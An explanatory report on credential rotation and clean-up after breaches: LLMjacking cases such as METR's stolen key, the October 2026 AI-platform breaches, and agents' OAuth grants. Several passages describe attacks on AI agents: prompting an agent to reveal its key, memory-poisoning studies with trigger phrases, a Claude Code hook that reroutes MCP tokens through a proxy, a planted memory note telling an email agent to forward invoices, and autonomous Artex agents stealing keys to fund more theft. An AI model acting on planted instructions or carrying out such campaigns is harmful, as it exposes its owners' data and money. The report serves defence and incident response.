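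In August 2026, an intruder at Zeabur went from a customer's program to the root key of the company's Amazon account in just over three hours. *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) dates the first unusual request to 02:34 UTC on 27 August and the first use of the root key to 05:45. On the way, the intruder tested a whole file of old API keys, which had no expiry date and no limits on what they could do. Zeabur learned of the breach 24 hours after the first unusual request, when someone reported that a key was being abused.

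Lin, Zeabur's founder, writes that the company then "disabled or rotated every internal administrative key, database password, and cache password". On 4 September Zeabur (2026) announced on its status page that it had finished "a comprehensive rotation of relevant internal credentials" and that the affected systems were secure.

A second breach followed on 14 and 15 October, 48 days after the first. The attacker got in with long-lived administrator credentials that Zeabur had stored in plain text, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). Some management pages were also reachable from the internet. The attacker gained access to data from 321,810 accounts and the names and values of more than 3.2 million environment variables. Zeabur also confirmed administrator logins to 101 servers belonging to 92 users.

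Zeabur says the attacker may have obtained the credentials in August, but nobody has confirmed this. Joseph Perry, a researcher at the security company Arcova, says that Zeabur failed to rotate some administrator credentials after August, including tokens that had been active since January 2024. If he is right, Zeabur's claim of "every" credential covered only those its staff knew about. Similarly, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the October LiteLLM release to a master key that nobody had revoked.

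A team can look for such leftovers without relying on its own list by asking each service for every credential that still works, sorted oldest first. Any credential created before the rotation began has not been rotated. At Zeabur, a token from January 2024 would have been near the top, if the system recorded issue dates. Cardiet recommends that Trivy's users run the same check for tokens issued before April 2026 that are still in use.

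Zeabur's second mistake during the October breach was replacing a key while the intruder could still read its backups. As configured, the next backup copied the new key, and the intruder took it from there within hours. The team should have paused the backup job or sent the backups somewhere the intruder couldn't read before creating the key.

Because of both mistakes, customers had to replace all their stored secrets again. Zeabur told them to do this even if they had already done so after August, since the attacker could have read the new ones too. According to the technology site Kocpc, Zeabur also warned that altering a variable's name did not protect it if its value had a recognisable format, such as that of an OpenAI or Amazon key. Zeabur announced in October that it would close by the end of the year, citing both the breaches and a system that had become too complex to maintain.

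### Immediate cut-off or a 24-hour overlap

Revoking a credential before its replacement is ready causes an outage. Leaving the old one working for another day avoids this but gives the thief another day. For the invented company, suppose the applications behind the gateway lose $2,000 for every hour without access to a model. Revoking all 12 provider keys immediately and spending four hours on replacements costs $8,000. If a thief could spend $1,500 an hour with the stolen keys, a 24-hour overlap could cost $36,000. The overlap is cheaper only if the chance that the thief uses the keys is below about 22%:

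$$\frac{4 \times 2{,}000}{24 \times 1{,}500} = \frac{8{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 0.22$$

A middle option, once the intruder can't read new secrets, is to install the replacement keys one at a time and revoke each old key as soon as its replacement works. The last old key then stays valid for four hours.

| Approach | Outage | Longest extra access | Cost if the thief uses the keys | Cost if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
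| Revoke all 12 immediately | 4 hours | None | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Replace and revoke one by one | None planned | 4 hours | Up to $6,000 | $0 |
| Overlap of 24 hours | None planned | 24 hours | Up to $36,000 | $0 |

On these numbers, working one key at a time is the best choice. Three people working in parallel would finish in 80 minutes and reduce the maximum loss to $2,000. But the best choice depends on the thief's spending rate, which the company doesn't know. At $3,000 an hour, working one key at a time for four hours could cost $12,000, and immediate revocation would be cheaper if the thief was certain to use the keys. A thief who sees keys being cancelled may also spend faster on the others.

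The calculation covers only bills, so it doesn't apply to credentials that give access to the secret store or customers' data, or that can sign software. Another day of access through one of these could do far more harm than the outage. The team should revoke them immediately, along with any key that someone is already abusing. A longer overlap is easier to justify for a credential such as a database password that works only inside a network the intruder has left, especially if a hospital or a payment system depends on it.

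If a team keeps the old credential active alongside the new one, it should set an end time and reduce what the old credential can do until then. Some services let the team restrict a key to the company's own network addresses or lower its spending limit. The team can then treat any attempt to use the key from another address as a warning.

Organizations often delay replacing credentials because they fear breaking something, and that fear has some basis. On 6 May 2026, the security company Fluid Attacks left some credentials out of the new configuration during a scheduled rotation. Customers' pipelines and integrations had problems for about 39 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Fluid Attacks incident* (2026). This is a single case, and an emergency rotation could go worse than a planned one. Still, 39 minutes of disruption is short compared with another day of access for an attacker.

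### How often leaked credentials still work

In August 2026 an organisation whose credentials were in the archive stolen through Trivy and LiteLLM told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had rotated everything. Beaumont checked that the organisation's disclosure policy allowed him to test credentials, then tried them, and they still worked. Cardiet, who recounts this, rightly calls it a single data point, since Beaumont didn't name the organisation.

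Larger measurements suggest that the problem is common. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub and tests whether the credentials it finds are valid. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* reports that 70% of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked when it tested them again. The company can test only credentials that it can safely check with a service, so the figure leaves out many passwords and private keys.

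That 70% is probably too high for a company that knows about a break-in, because many of the owners in GitGuardian's sample may never have noticed the leak. But owners were slow to act even after the widely publicised Shai-Hulud 2.0 theft, when most of the stolen npm tokens still worked on 1 December. That measurement came soon after the theft, so it is better evidence of how quickly people respond than of how long a forgotten credential lasts.

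*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) found a similar lack of action, but it measured whether owners removed newly leaked secrets from public GitHub repositories, not whether the secrets still worked. About 81% of the secrets remained in place over roughly two weeks. The researchers didn't test them because using other people's credentials would have raised ethical problems. Some owners may have revoked a key without deleting the text, while others may have deleted the text and left the key working, which is more dangerous because the problem then looks solved.

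Credentials can cause damage long after someone shares them. Virtualizor, which makes software for managing virtual servers, investigated attacks in which stolen passwords still opened customers' machines. Some were more than a year old, and the owners had not changed them after their support tickets were resolved.

A team can check whether its rotation worked by testing each old credential with a harmless request, such as listing the available models. It should first send the same request with the new credential to confirm that the test works. The old credential should then return an explicit error saying that it is invalid. A time-out is inconclusive, and an error such as "permission denied" may mean that the service still recognises the credential but doesn't allow that request. Cached look-ups and unexpired tokens can keep access open after a credential is revoked, so the team should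 repeat the test once the longest token lifetime has passed.

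## Stolen keys to AI model services

LLMjacking, a name that Sysdig coined, means using hosted language models without permission, through stolen credentials or servers left open to the internet.

### What a stolen key allows

The provider bills the key's owner for every request, so the thief can use the models for free or sell the access. The thief can also use the key to attack someone else, for example by running a hacking agent, and the provider's records will show those requests under the key owner's account.

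Some keys give access to more than the models. Customers can often upload files and fine-tune models, which means training them further on their own examples. A key with full permissions may let a thief read those files or run the fine-tuned models, while a key limited to sending prompts won't. What a key allows can change, so the owner needs to check its current permissions. For example, developers used to put certain Google Cloud keys in public code, where they seemed harmless. By February 2026, researchers had found that these keys also worked for Gemini, Google's language model, and exposed private data, according to the OECD's *Exposed Google API Keys Enable Unauthorized Access to Gemini AI and Data* (2026).

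An ordinary provider key doesn't let a thief download the provider's models, log in to the owner's servers or change the account's billing settings. A stolen cloud credential can be much more powerful, because the big cloud companies sell models alongside storage and servers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in several cases Mandiant investigated, attackers turned on AI services that had been off in the victim's cloud account. A company can therefore be billed for a cloud provider's models even if it has never used them.

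A gateway's virtual keys are normally weaker, but Help Net Security also describes an attacker who turned ordinary keys into administrator credentials through CVE-2026-40217. This flaw was in the LiteLLM gateway's own code and was separate from the poisoned March and October releases. If the invented company's gateway had such a flaw, its 300 user keys would no longer belong at the bottom of the revocation list.

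### Three weeks on METR's key

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, lost a provider key in March 2026. A researcher was running agents on a personal rented server outside METR's infrastructure. The researcher meant the server to be reachable from the internet only after a Google login, but a fault in the AI-written application silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days.

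METR (2026) suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal its key. They also added an SSH key to the server.

Over the next three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose that money itself. The average rate was:

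$$\frac{\$600{,}000}{21 \text{ days}} \approx \$28{,}600 \text{ a day}$$

At the time, METR could not have set a spending limit on this kind of key. A cap of $1,000 a day would have limited the attacker's use to $21,000, or 3.5% of the actual total. METR would probably have lost even less, because staff would have noticed a key that kept reaching its limit. But a cap has to allow for the owner's normal spending. If METR's evaluations had needed $10,000 a day, a cap at that level would still have let the attacker use up to $210,000.

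The theft went unnoticed because it resembled METR's normal work. Staff often run evaluations that use huge numbers of tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure usage. They were also accustomed to odd rate-limit errors, many of which didn't reflect high usage. Some users couldn't see rate-limited requests on the internal dashboard, and the credits were free, so no large invoice arrived. Staff eventually recognised that the increase in usage wasn't part of any evaluation. An organisation with such irregular usage would probably do better to check it against a schedule of planned work than to wait for an unusually large number.

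METR then revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server, copied its disk, and replaced every credential stored on it. It copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and notified the AI company whose credits the thief had used. METR found no compromise beyond the one key. Its security consultant, Calif, which was one of the firms that found the PHP2Shell flaws, checked this conclusion.

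In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to the most advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, phished staff and used agents to look for weaknesses. METR found no sign that the hackers had reached any non-public data, and it doesn't link them to the March theft.

### The October breaches

In October 2026 thieves targeted the platforms where developers keep their keys. Breaching one such platform could give them many customers' keys at once. On 30 October Wiz published a list of nine platforms that had disclosed incidents that month, and by early November the list had grown to 14, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). iTnews later reported 15. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame all the intrusions on one group. Some of the increase may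 come from companies checking their logs after a competitor announced a breach.

OpenCode makes a coding agent, and its Console service lets a team share model access without giving each member the provider keys. On 16 October an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and may have exposed the keys they had saved for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Affected users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

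Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, had two security incidents. In the first, which it detected on 6 October, someone used internal credentials to read environment variables belonging to a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks found no evidence of access to models, training data or prompts.

In the second, worse incident, an attacker got into Fireworks' account with its cloud provider and from there into its development system, according to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The attacker took payment information, some datasets and AI chats belonging to about 1% of users of Notion, a workspace app. Anyone who had pasted a password or API key into one of those chats had to replace it.

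Fireworks told its partners about this intrusion on 2 November, when it seemed to affect only synthetic test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its files there the next morning. The warning that real records might be involved came on 6 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion was right to act before it had confirmation, although deleting the files couldn't undo the copying.

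Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, said that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers break into Cursor, a code editor whose store then distributed a malicious extension. He called this preliminary, and Infobae notes that neither company's official statements confirm it.

### The quiet days before the bill

Wiz tracked two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the affected platforms. Within 30 minutes of each theft, someone sent a single request from a home internet address to test several organisations' keys at once.

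The first key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, and about 90% of them succeeded. The second key had restrictions and appeared seven days after the theft in what looked like a pool of keys for resale. A single address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Wiz saw the same version of the same program test both keys before the heavy use.

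The delays of four and seven days come from only two keys and may not be typical. Still, they show that a week without unusual charges is poor evidence that a key hasn't been stolen. A spending alert would have fired only once the heavy use began, but an alert for calls from unfamiliar addresses could have warned the owner days earlier.

Wiz estimates that calls made with the two keys cost more than $100,000 at list prices, or about 6 cents per successful call if the total was close to $100,000. Google's Threat Intelligence Group describes a case in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 per call. Calls cost more with expensive models and long prompts, so an alert based on the number of calls can miss a very costly theft.

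Google and Mandiant saw charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" and totals of up to $1 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. The consultancy KPMG describes a three-person team in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month and was charged more than $82,000 over 48 hours.

These rates affect the invented company's choice between revoking its 12 provider keys immediately, losing $8,000 in business, and replacing them one by one over four hours. The last column shows how much a thief would spend in those four hours at each rate.

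| Case | Charges | Period | Average per hour | Four more hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $600,000 | 21 days | $1,190 | $4,800 |
| Three-person team | $82,000 | 48 hours | $1,710 | $6,800 |
| Mandiant's cases, single day | $100,000 | 24 hours | $4,170 | $16,700 |
| Google's 500,000 calls | $1,000,000 | 8 hours | $125,000 | $500,000 |

At the two higher rates, revoking the keys immediately is clearly cheaper if the thief uses them. The table probably overstates the usual loss, because people tend to report the worst cases and victims call in Mandiant for serious ones. But an owner can't tell in the first hour how fast a thief will spend, and a mistake costs far more in the last row than in the first.

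### Resale or distillation

Google found that one group often steals the access and another sells it. The sellers run "LLM Mixers", services that combine many stolen keys and pass customers' requests through them. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google infers from the price that the service can profit only by using stolen keys.

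Sellers elsewhere offer discounts of up to 97%, and some promise free replacements for blocked accounts, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Revoking stolen keys still hurts sellers. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims had cancelled theirs.

Some resellers limit their use of each key by spreading requests over many accounts so that no single bill looks suspicious, as Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* explains. One service that Sysdig studied in early 2025 had 55 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone.

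Some of the platforms breached in October suspect a different use. OpenCode called its breach part of a "large-scale distillation attack", and CommandCode also blamed distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can reproduce some of the better model's abilities without access to its weights. It requires a very large number of outputs, so someone doing it has a reason to want cheap or stolen keys.

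In September Google said that distillation campaigns against its models had become regular and that some involved more than 100 million prompts. SecurityBrief reports that the people behind the campaigns used stolen credentials, among other methods, to hide where the requests came from.

That shows distillers use stolen credentials, but not that they used the ones stolen in October. Railway also suspects that thieves sold its customers' keys for distillation, but it hasn't established whether its intruder ran the resale services. Wiz says only that distillation may increase demand for stolen keys. Fireworks believes its attackers wanted to sell access.

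The evidence for resale is stronger for now, because investigators have seen the resale services and their prices. Both explanations could be true of the same key, since a reseller's customers may include someone training a model. The content of the prompts might show which is happening, though the number of calls can't. Distillation would probably produce long runs of systematic questions, while a reseller's customers would ask about many unrelated topics. The owner should revoke the key in either case and keep the thief's prompts if the provider stored them.

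### Stolen keys that paid for more theft

Two investigations in late 2026 describe thieves who used stolen access to AI models to steal more access. Amazon reported on campaigns run with Artex, an open-source tool in which AI agents test systems for weaknesses. The agents searched the internet for AI gateways and application builders, took the provider keys from them, checked which ones worked and added those to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find further targets.

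Amazon learned this from decoy servers that imitated services providing access to language models. An agent includes its instructions and notes in its requests to a model, so Amazon received the agents' notes when they sent requests to a decoy. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* dates the activity from 3 October to 5 November, when Amazon disrupted it. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* puts the end in mid-November.

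The agent's notes name hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify every outcome and warns that some targets may not have been breached. The notes contain the agent's own conclusions, and language models sometimes report successes they haven't had. A company named in the notes has good reason to investigate, but the entry alone doesn't prove a theft.

Amazon links the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups connected to China. Cybernews lists Chinese-language prompts, Chinese time-zone settings and the choice of targets among the reasons. Attackers could fake the first two fairly easily. The FBI's alert about Artex summarises 11 earlier reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

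CloudSEK's study of a campaign it calls React2Keys covers 9 to 19 November. The attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from about 19,000 servers by exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in a common library for building websites. A patch had been available since December 2025. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* breaks the stolen credentials into categories that add up to 54,118, of which 2,989 (5.5%) were for AI services.

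The attacker used stolen Claude Code, OpenAI and Gemini accounts to continue the campaign and stolen cloud accounts to rent more servers. They also kept AI keys that had no credit left, in case the owners topped them up, so an empty balance is no reason to delay revoking a key. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* (2026) adds that the attacker put their own SSH key on compromised machines.

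The React2Keys figures also depend on the attacker's records. According to Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026), the server count comes from the attacker's own list of stolen secrets. Such a list can contain duplicates, expired keys and fake credentials from decoys, and a recovered log can be incomplete. CloudSEK's tool lets companies check whether they were exposed, but a company that gets no match should still revoke its keys if its server was vulnerable at the time.

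### Steps for the owner of a stolen key

The owner's work takes place mostly in the provider's or cloud company's account settings:

1. Revoke the key at the provider. Deleting it from a platform such as Fireworks or OpenCode leaves the key itself working.
2. List every key, user and service account in the affected account, and revoke any that nobody recognises.
3. Break down usage by key, model, region and hour, starting before the suspected theft.
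4. Export the usage records, audit logs and invoices before the provider deletes them.
5. Report the theft to the provider in writing and ask for a refund.

Advice differs on the first step. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm Safeguard told OpenCode's users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones. That order is risky if an old key has no spending limit.

A thief with enough permissions will often create new keys. UNC6993, a group that Google tracks, tried to create additional keys and turn on related services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on another attacker, who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts. A list of current accounts would include few of these, so the owner also has to search the audit log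 for deleted ones. Accounts with familiar names also need checking, because one attacker disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

The usage check has to cover every region of a cloud account, including those the company never uses. The Cloud Security Alliance describes attackers who spread their requests over several regions, which an alert set up for only one would miss. The attackers also check whether the account is recording model requests and try to switch the recording off, so a gap in those records during the theft is suspicious in itself. The owner should look for spikes in usage and for smaller signs, such as a single call from an unknown address or to a model nobody at the company uses.

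A company with a gateway can often calculate the thief's share of the bill. Suppose the provider charges the invented company $52,000 for one week, and the gateway's records account for $11,000 of requests. The other $41,000 went around the gateway:

$$\$52{,}000 - \$11{,}000 = \$41{,}000$$

The company can claim that amount once it has ruled out legitimate programs that call the provider directly. But if the thief used a stolen virtual key, their requests went through the gateway and are included in the $11,000, so the company also needs to compare each user's spending with earlier weeks.

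### Which providers give refunds

The clearest comparison of refund practice comes from the claims that followed Railway's October breach. iTnews lists how the providers were responding when Railway published its report:

| Provider | Response to claims |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Had begun refunds under its fraud policy |
| Google | Had begun refunds under its fraud policy |
| OpenAI | Reviewing each case |
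| SpaceXAI | Reviewing each case |
| Anthropic | Still in discussions |
| OpenRouter, which resells access to many models | Enforcing the no-refund policy in its terms |

This is Railway's account of one large incident, and a single customer who published a key by mistake might get a different answer. Other platforms may not match Railway's promise to cover the rest, but owners should still ask both the provider and the platform that lost the key.

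A claim is stronger if it compares the thief's use with the owner's normal use. In *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, for example, a Google customer reports about 100,000 successful requests in a single day after more than 30 days of almost none. There were also about 1.25 million failed requests, which suggests that a script was trying different formats until one worked. The customer found no new users in the app's login records that week who could have caused the traffic. Nobody has independently verified the report, but the provider can check each of these figures against its own records.

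## Credentials and stored state of AI agents

An agent's credentials can give access to a company's mail, documents and customer records. They usually come from several services, and each service has to revoke its own. The agent also saves notes and settings between sessions. An intruder who has altered these may still influence what the agent does after the clean-up, even though every credential has been replaced.

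### One request through the layers

An agent gets access to other systems in three main ways. The first is a user-delegated OAuth grant, which an employee approves on a consent screen. Google issues access and refresh tokens tied to the application's client ID (its public identifier), and the application stores them on its own servers (Agarwal, 2026, *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*).

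The second is a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The agent logs in with the account's key, so it doesn't need an employee's password.

A tool server offers the model a set of actions in another service, such as opening a ticket. The MCP standard forbids the tool server from passing the agent's token to that service, so the server needs its own credential for it. The agent's owner may never see this credential, especially if another company runs the tool server.

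Suppose an employee of the invented company asks its agent to find a customer's complaint in her mailbox and open a ticket about it.

| Step | Credential | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee's browser sends the request to the agent | Session cookie | Her browser and the agent's list of sessions |
| 2. The agent sends a prompt to the gateway | Virtual key | The agent's settings |
| 3. The gateway forwards it to a model provider | Provider key | The gateway |
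| 4. The model replies, asking to search the mailbox | None | |
| 5. The agent searches the mailbox | Access token, obtained with a refresh token | The secret store and the agent's memory |
| 6. The agent asks the tool server to open a ticket | Token for the tool server | The secret store |
| 7. The tool server opens the ticket | The server's own token for the issue tracker | The tool server |

The model itself needs no credential because it only writes action requests as text, and the agent program carries them out. Replacing the virtual key or the provider key therefore has no effect on steps 5 to 7.

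### Revoking the agent's four grants

Changing the employee's password may not affect those steps either. The mail service checks a refresh token against its own record of the grant, and services differ on whether a new password cancels the token. Google's developer documentation says that a password change can revoke refresh tokens that cover Gmail, but doesn't list the same rule for tokens that cover only other services. An employee could change her password, see the agent lose access to her mail, and wrongly assume it had lost access to everything else.

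The hypothetical agent's four grants cover mail, shared documents, customer records and the issue tracker. If the mailbox is on Gmail, her password change revokes at most one of them. All four would remain valid even if the company replaced its 12 provider keys or deleted the agent's server.

| Grant | Who approved it | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The employee | Remove the agent's access in the mail service's settings |
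| Shared documents | An administrator, who let a service account act for all staff | Delete the account's key and remove its permission to act for staff |
| Customer records | An administrator, using an account made for the agent | Revoke the refresh token and disable the account |
| Issue tracker | An engineer, through the tool server | Revoke the agent's token at the tool server |

The documents grant is the most dangerous of the four, because one stolen key lets a thief act as any employee. The grant may not appear in employees' own lists of approved applications, so an administrator has to look for it in the company-wide settings.

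The tool server's own token for the tracker isn't among the 342 credentials on the company's list. An intruder with only the agent's token could use the tool server but couldn't read the token stored there. Revoking the agent's token is enough unless the intruder could have read the tool server's files, in which case the company also has to revoke the server's token at the tracker.

The work goes in this order:

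1. Stop the agent. Any later use of its grants is then suspicious.
2. Find the application by its client ID, since another application can have the same name, and revoke its access for every user who approved it.
3. List each service account's keys and delete all those the intruder could have read or created.
4. If the company registered the application itself, replace its client secret, the password the application uses when it requests tokens.
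5. Check what the agent's identity did during the intrusion, such as adding mail-forwarding rules, sharing links or approving other applications.
6. Approve the agent again only after checking its stored state.

Replacing only the client secret is risky because the grant remains in place. A thief often needs the secret to use a stolen refresh token, but the old token may work again for anyone who gets the new secret. A "disconnect" button in the agent's own settings may also delete only the agent's copy of the token without revoking it.

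### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from this connection to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The attackers then searched the data for Amazon keys, passwords and other credentials. The 104 tokens that Cloudflare found in its stolen support cases were part of this theft.

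The customers had no flaw of their own to patch. According to Mandiant findings that Salesloft published, an intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's Amazon environment and took the customers' tokens there.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection, 12 days after the first known theft. But Drift also connected to other services. Google found that the attackers had used tokens for Drift's email feature on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off Drift's connection to Workspace, and on 28 August advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

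Customers who acted only on the first announcement would have checked Salesforce and left Drift's other connections alone. After a breach at a supplier, a company should list every service it has ever connected to that supplier and revoke all of those connections, even if the first report names only one.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

In June 2025 the start-up Context.ai released AI Office Suite, whose agents made documents and presentations and could act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into the product's Amazon environment in March 2026. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to an infection at Context.ai in about February with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and session data. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one affected customer and shut down the environment and the product.

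By then the intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from Vercel. Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant permissions that broad.

Vercel says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and then entered an internal environment. There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value back. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered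 what they said was the stolen data for $2 million.

Shutting down the product didn't end the grant, because Google held the record of it and the thief had a copy of the token. Before deleting anything, a supplier in this position should use its own copies of the tokens to revoke every one at the issuing service, or have that service disable the whole application. If it deletes its token database first, it can no longer revoke the tokens one by one.

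Neither Vercel's bulletin nor Context.ai's statement explains how this grant ended. Borecraft (2026) reports that Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security found that the grant belonged to a Context.ai browser extension, since removed, and that Google had deleted the underlying account. Deleting the account could have cut off every user's tokens at once, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai has confirmed this.

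Vercel published the application's client ID so that other organisations could search for it. The company estimates that the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of users. An administrator who finds the ID in old logs should investigate even if the application no longer works, because the tokens may have worked for weeks. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after disclosing it.

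### How stored text influences an agent

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an agent's program saves text and adds it to later prompts. The model can't reliably tell which of that text came from an intruder. Suppose an intruder saves a note in the memory of a company's email agent, telling it to send copies of all invoices to an outside address. A patch won't delete the note, because the note is stored data. After the company replaces the agent's email token, the agent could use the new token to send the invoices, and the intruder wouldn't need a credential.

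Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, measured how well such planted text works on agents that save past questions and answers and use similar ones as examples. The attacker could only ask questions, like any other user, but shared the agent's memory with the victim. In one test, the attacker tried to make a medical-records agent fetch one patient's data when asked about another.

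The attacker added a hint to questions that led the agent to write false reasoning itself, and shortened the hint step by step until the saved question looked ordinary. More than 95% of the malicious records entered the agent's memory, and on most datasets over 70% of the attacks then changed the agent's answer to the victim.

These tests were easier for the attacker than many real systems would be. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on medical-records agents with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The attack was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate records, which compete with the planted ones for a place in the prompt. All three models are small or old by late 2026, so the figures may not apply to current agents. But the result is a reason to restore a good backup of the memory instead of leaving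 it empty.

An intruder who can write to the database directly has an easier task. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted records in the memories or document collections of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent. They tuned a short trigger phrase so that the agents would retrieve the planted records whenever the phrase appeared. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. The agents' normal performance fell by 1% or less, so their owners would probably not have noticed.

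With so few bad records, spot checks are unreliable. If 10 of 10,000 records are malicious and a reviewer reads 500 chosen at random, the chance of seeing even one is about 40%:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{500}{10{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

It is better to select records by date and author, and to read everything added since the start of the log-search period.

### Claude Code and token rotation

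An intruder can also influence an agent through its tool settings. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (May 2026) demonstrated this on Anthropic's coding agent. The attack starts when a developer installs a malicious npm package. The package edits `.claude.json`, a settings file in the developer's home folder, to mark common project folders as trusted. When the developer copies a project containing a malicious hook into one of these folders, Claude Code runs the hook without prompting for approval.

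The hook replaces a tool server's address with the address of a proxy the attacker controls. Mitiga used the tool server of Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira. Claude Code still worked normally, but its access token now passed through the proxy.

The hook runs every time Claude Code loads, so if the developer corrects the address, the hook changes it back. If the developer revokes the token and logs in again, the new token also goes through the proxy. As with the RAGFlow hook, the developer has to remove the package and the hook and restore the settings before replacing the token.

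Mitiga reported the problem to Anthropic on 10 April. By Mitiga's account, Anthropic replied two days later that the problem was out of scope because the user must consent first. SecurityWeek compares this to Anthropic's response to an earlier report from another firm, Adversa. Mitiga accepts that the decision is defensible, since an attacker who can already run code on a laptop can do many other things.

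That is a reasonable way to decide what counts as a flaw in Claude Code, but it doesn't help someone clean up a laptop after an intruder has run code on it. Anyone who installed the poisoned October release of LiteLLM, for example, should check these settings before logging in to any tool server again.

Project folders need checking too. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes two earlier flaws in Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. An attacker could use hooks, tool-server settings and environment variables in a project's files to run commands or steal Anthropic API keys when someone opened the untrusted project. The attacker didn't have to get a malicious package onto the machine first.

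Service logs may not reveal the use of a stolen token. When Mitiga's researchers had Claude use a token they had captured, Atlassian's log showed a real user and an address belonging to Anthropic, as it would for normal work. Investigators should look for unusual tasks, such as a search for tickets that mention passwords.

### Inspecting and restoring each store

Before changing anything, the team should stop the agent and copy its stored state as evidence.

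| Store | What to look for | How to reset or restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | New entries containing instructions, addresses or account names | Restore a backup from before the intrusion |
| Instruction files, which the agent reads at the start of each session | Differences from the last reviewed version | Replace them with that version |
| Tool settings | Changed server addresses, local proxies, new hooks, trusted folders, actions that no longer need approval | Write a new file from an approved list |
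| Scheduled tasks | Creator, date and full text of each saved prompt | Disable all of them and re-enable each after review |
| Retrieved documents | Passages with no source document, and sources changed during the intrusion | Rebuild the database from protected originals |

A compromised store can reinfect one that has been cleaned. For example, a scheduled task might write a deleted note back into the memory, or the agent might copy an instruction from a retrieved document into its notes. The team should so restore all the stores before restarting the agent. If several agents share a memory, the team has to stop all of them.

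The invented company begins its log search at day −7, so it needs a memory backup from day −8 or earlier. Suppose it stops the agent when it detects the intruder on day 17, and the agent saves 50 notes a day. Restoring the day −8 backup loses 25 days of notes:

$$25 \times 50 = 1{,}250$$

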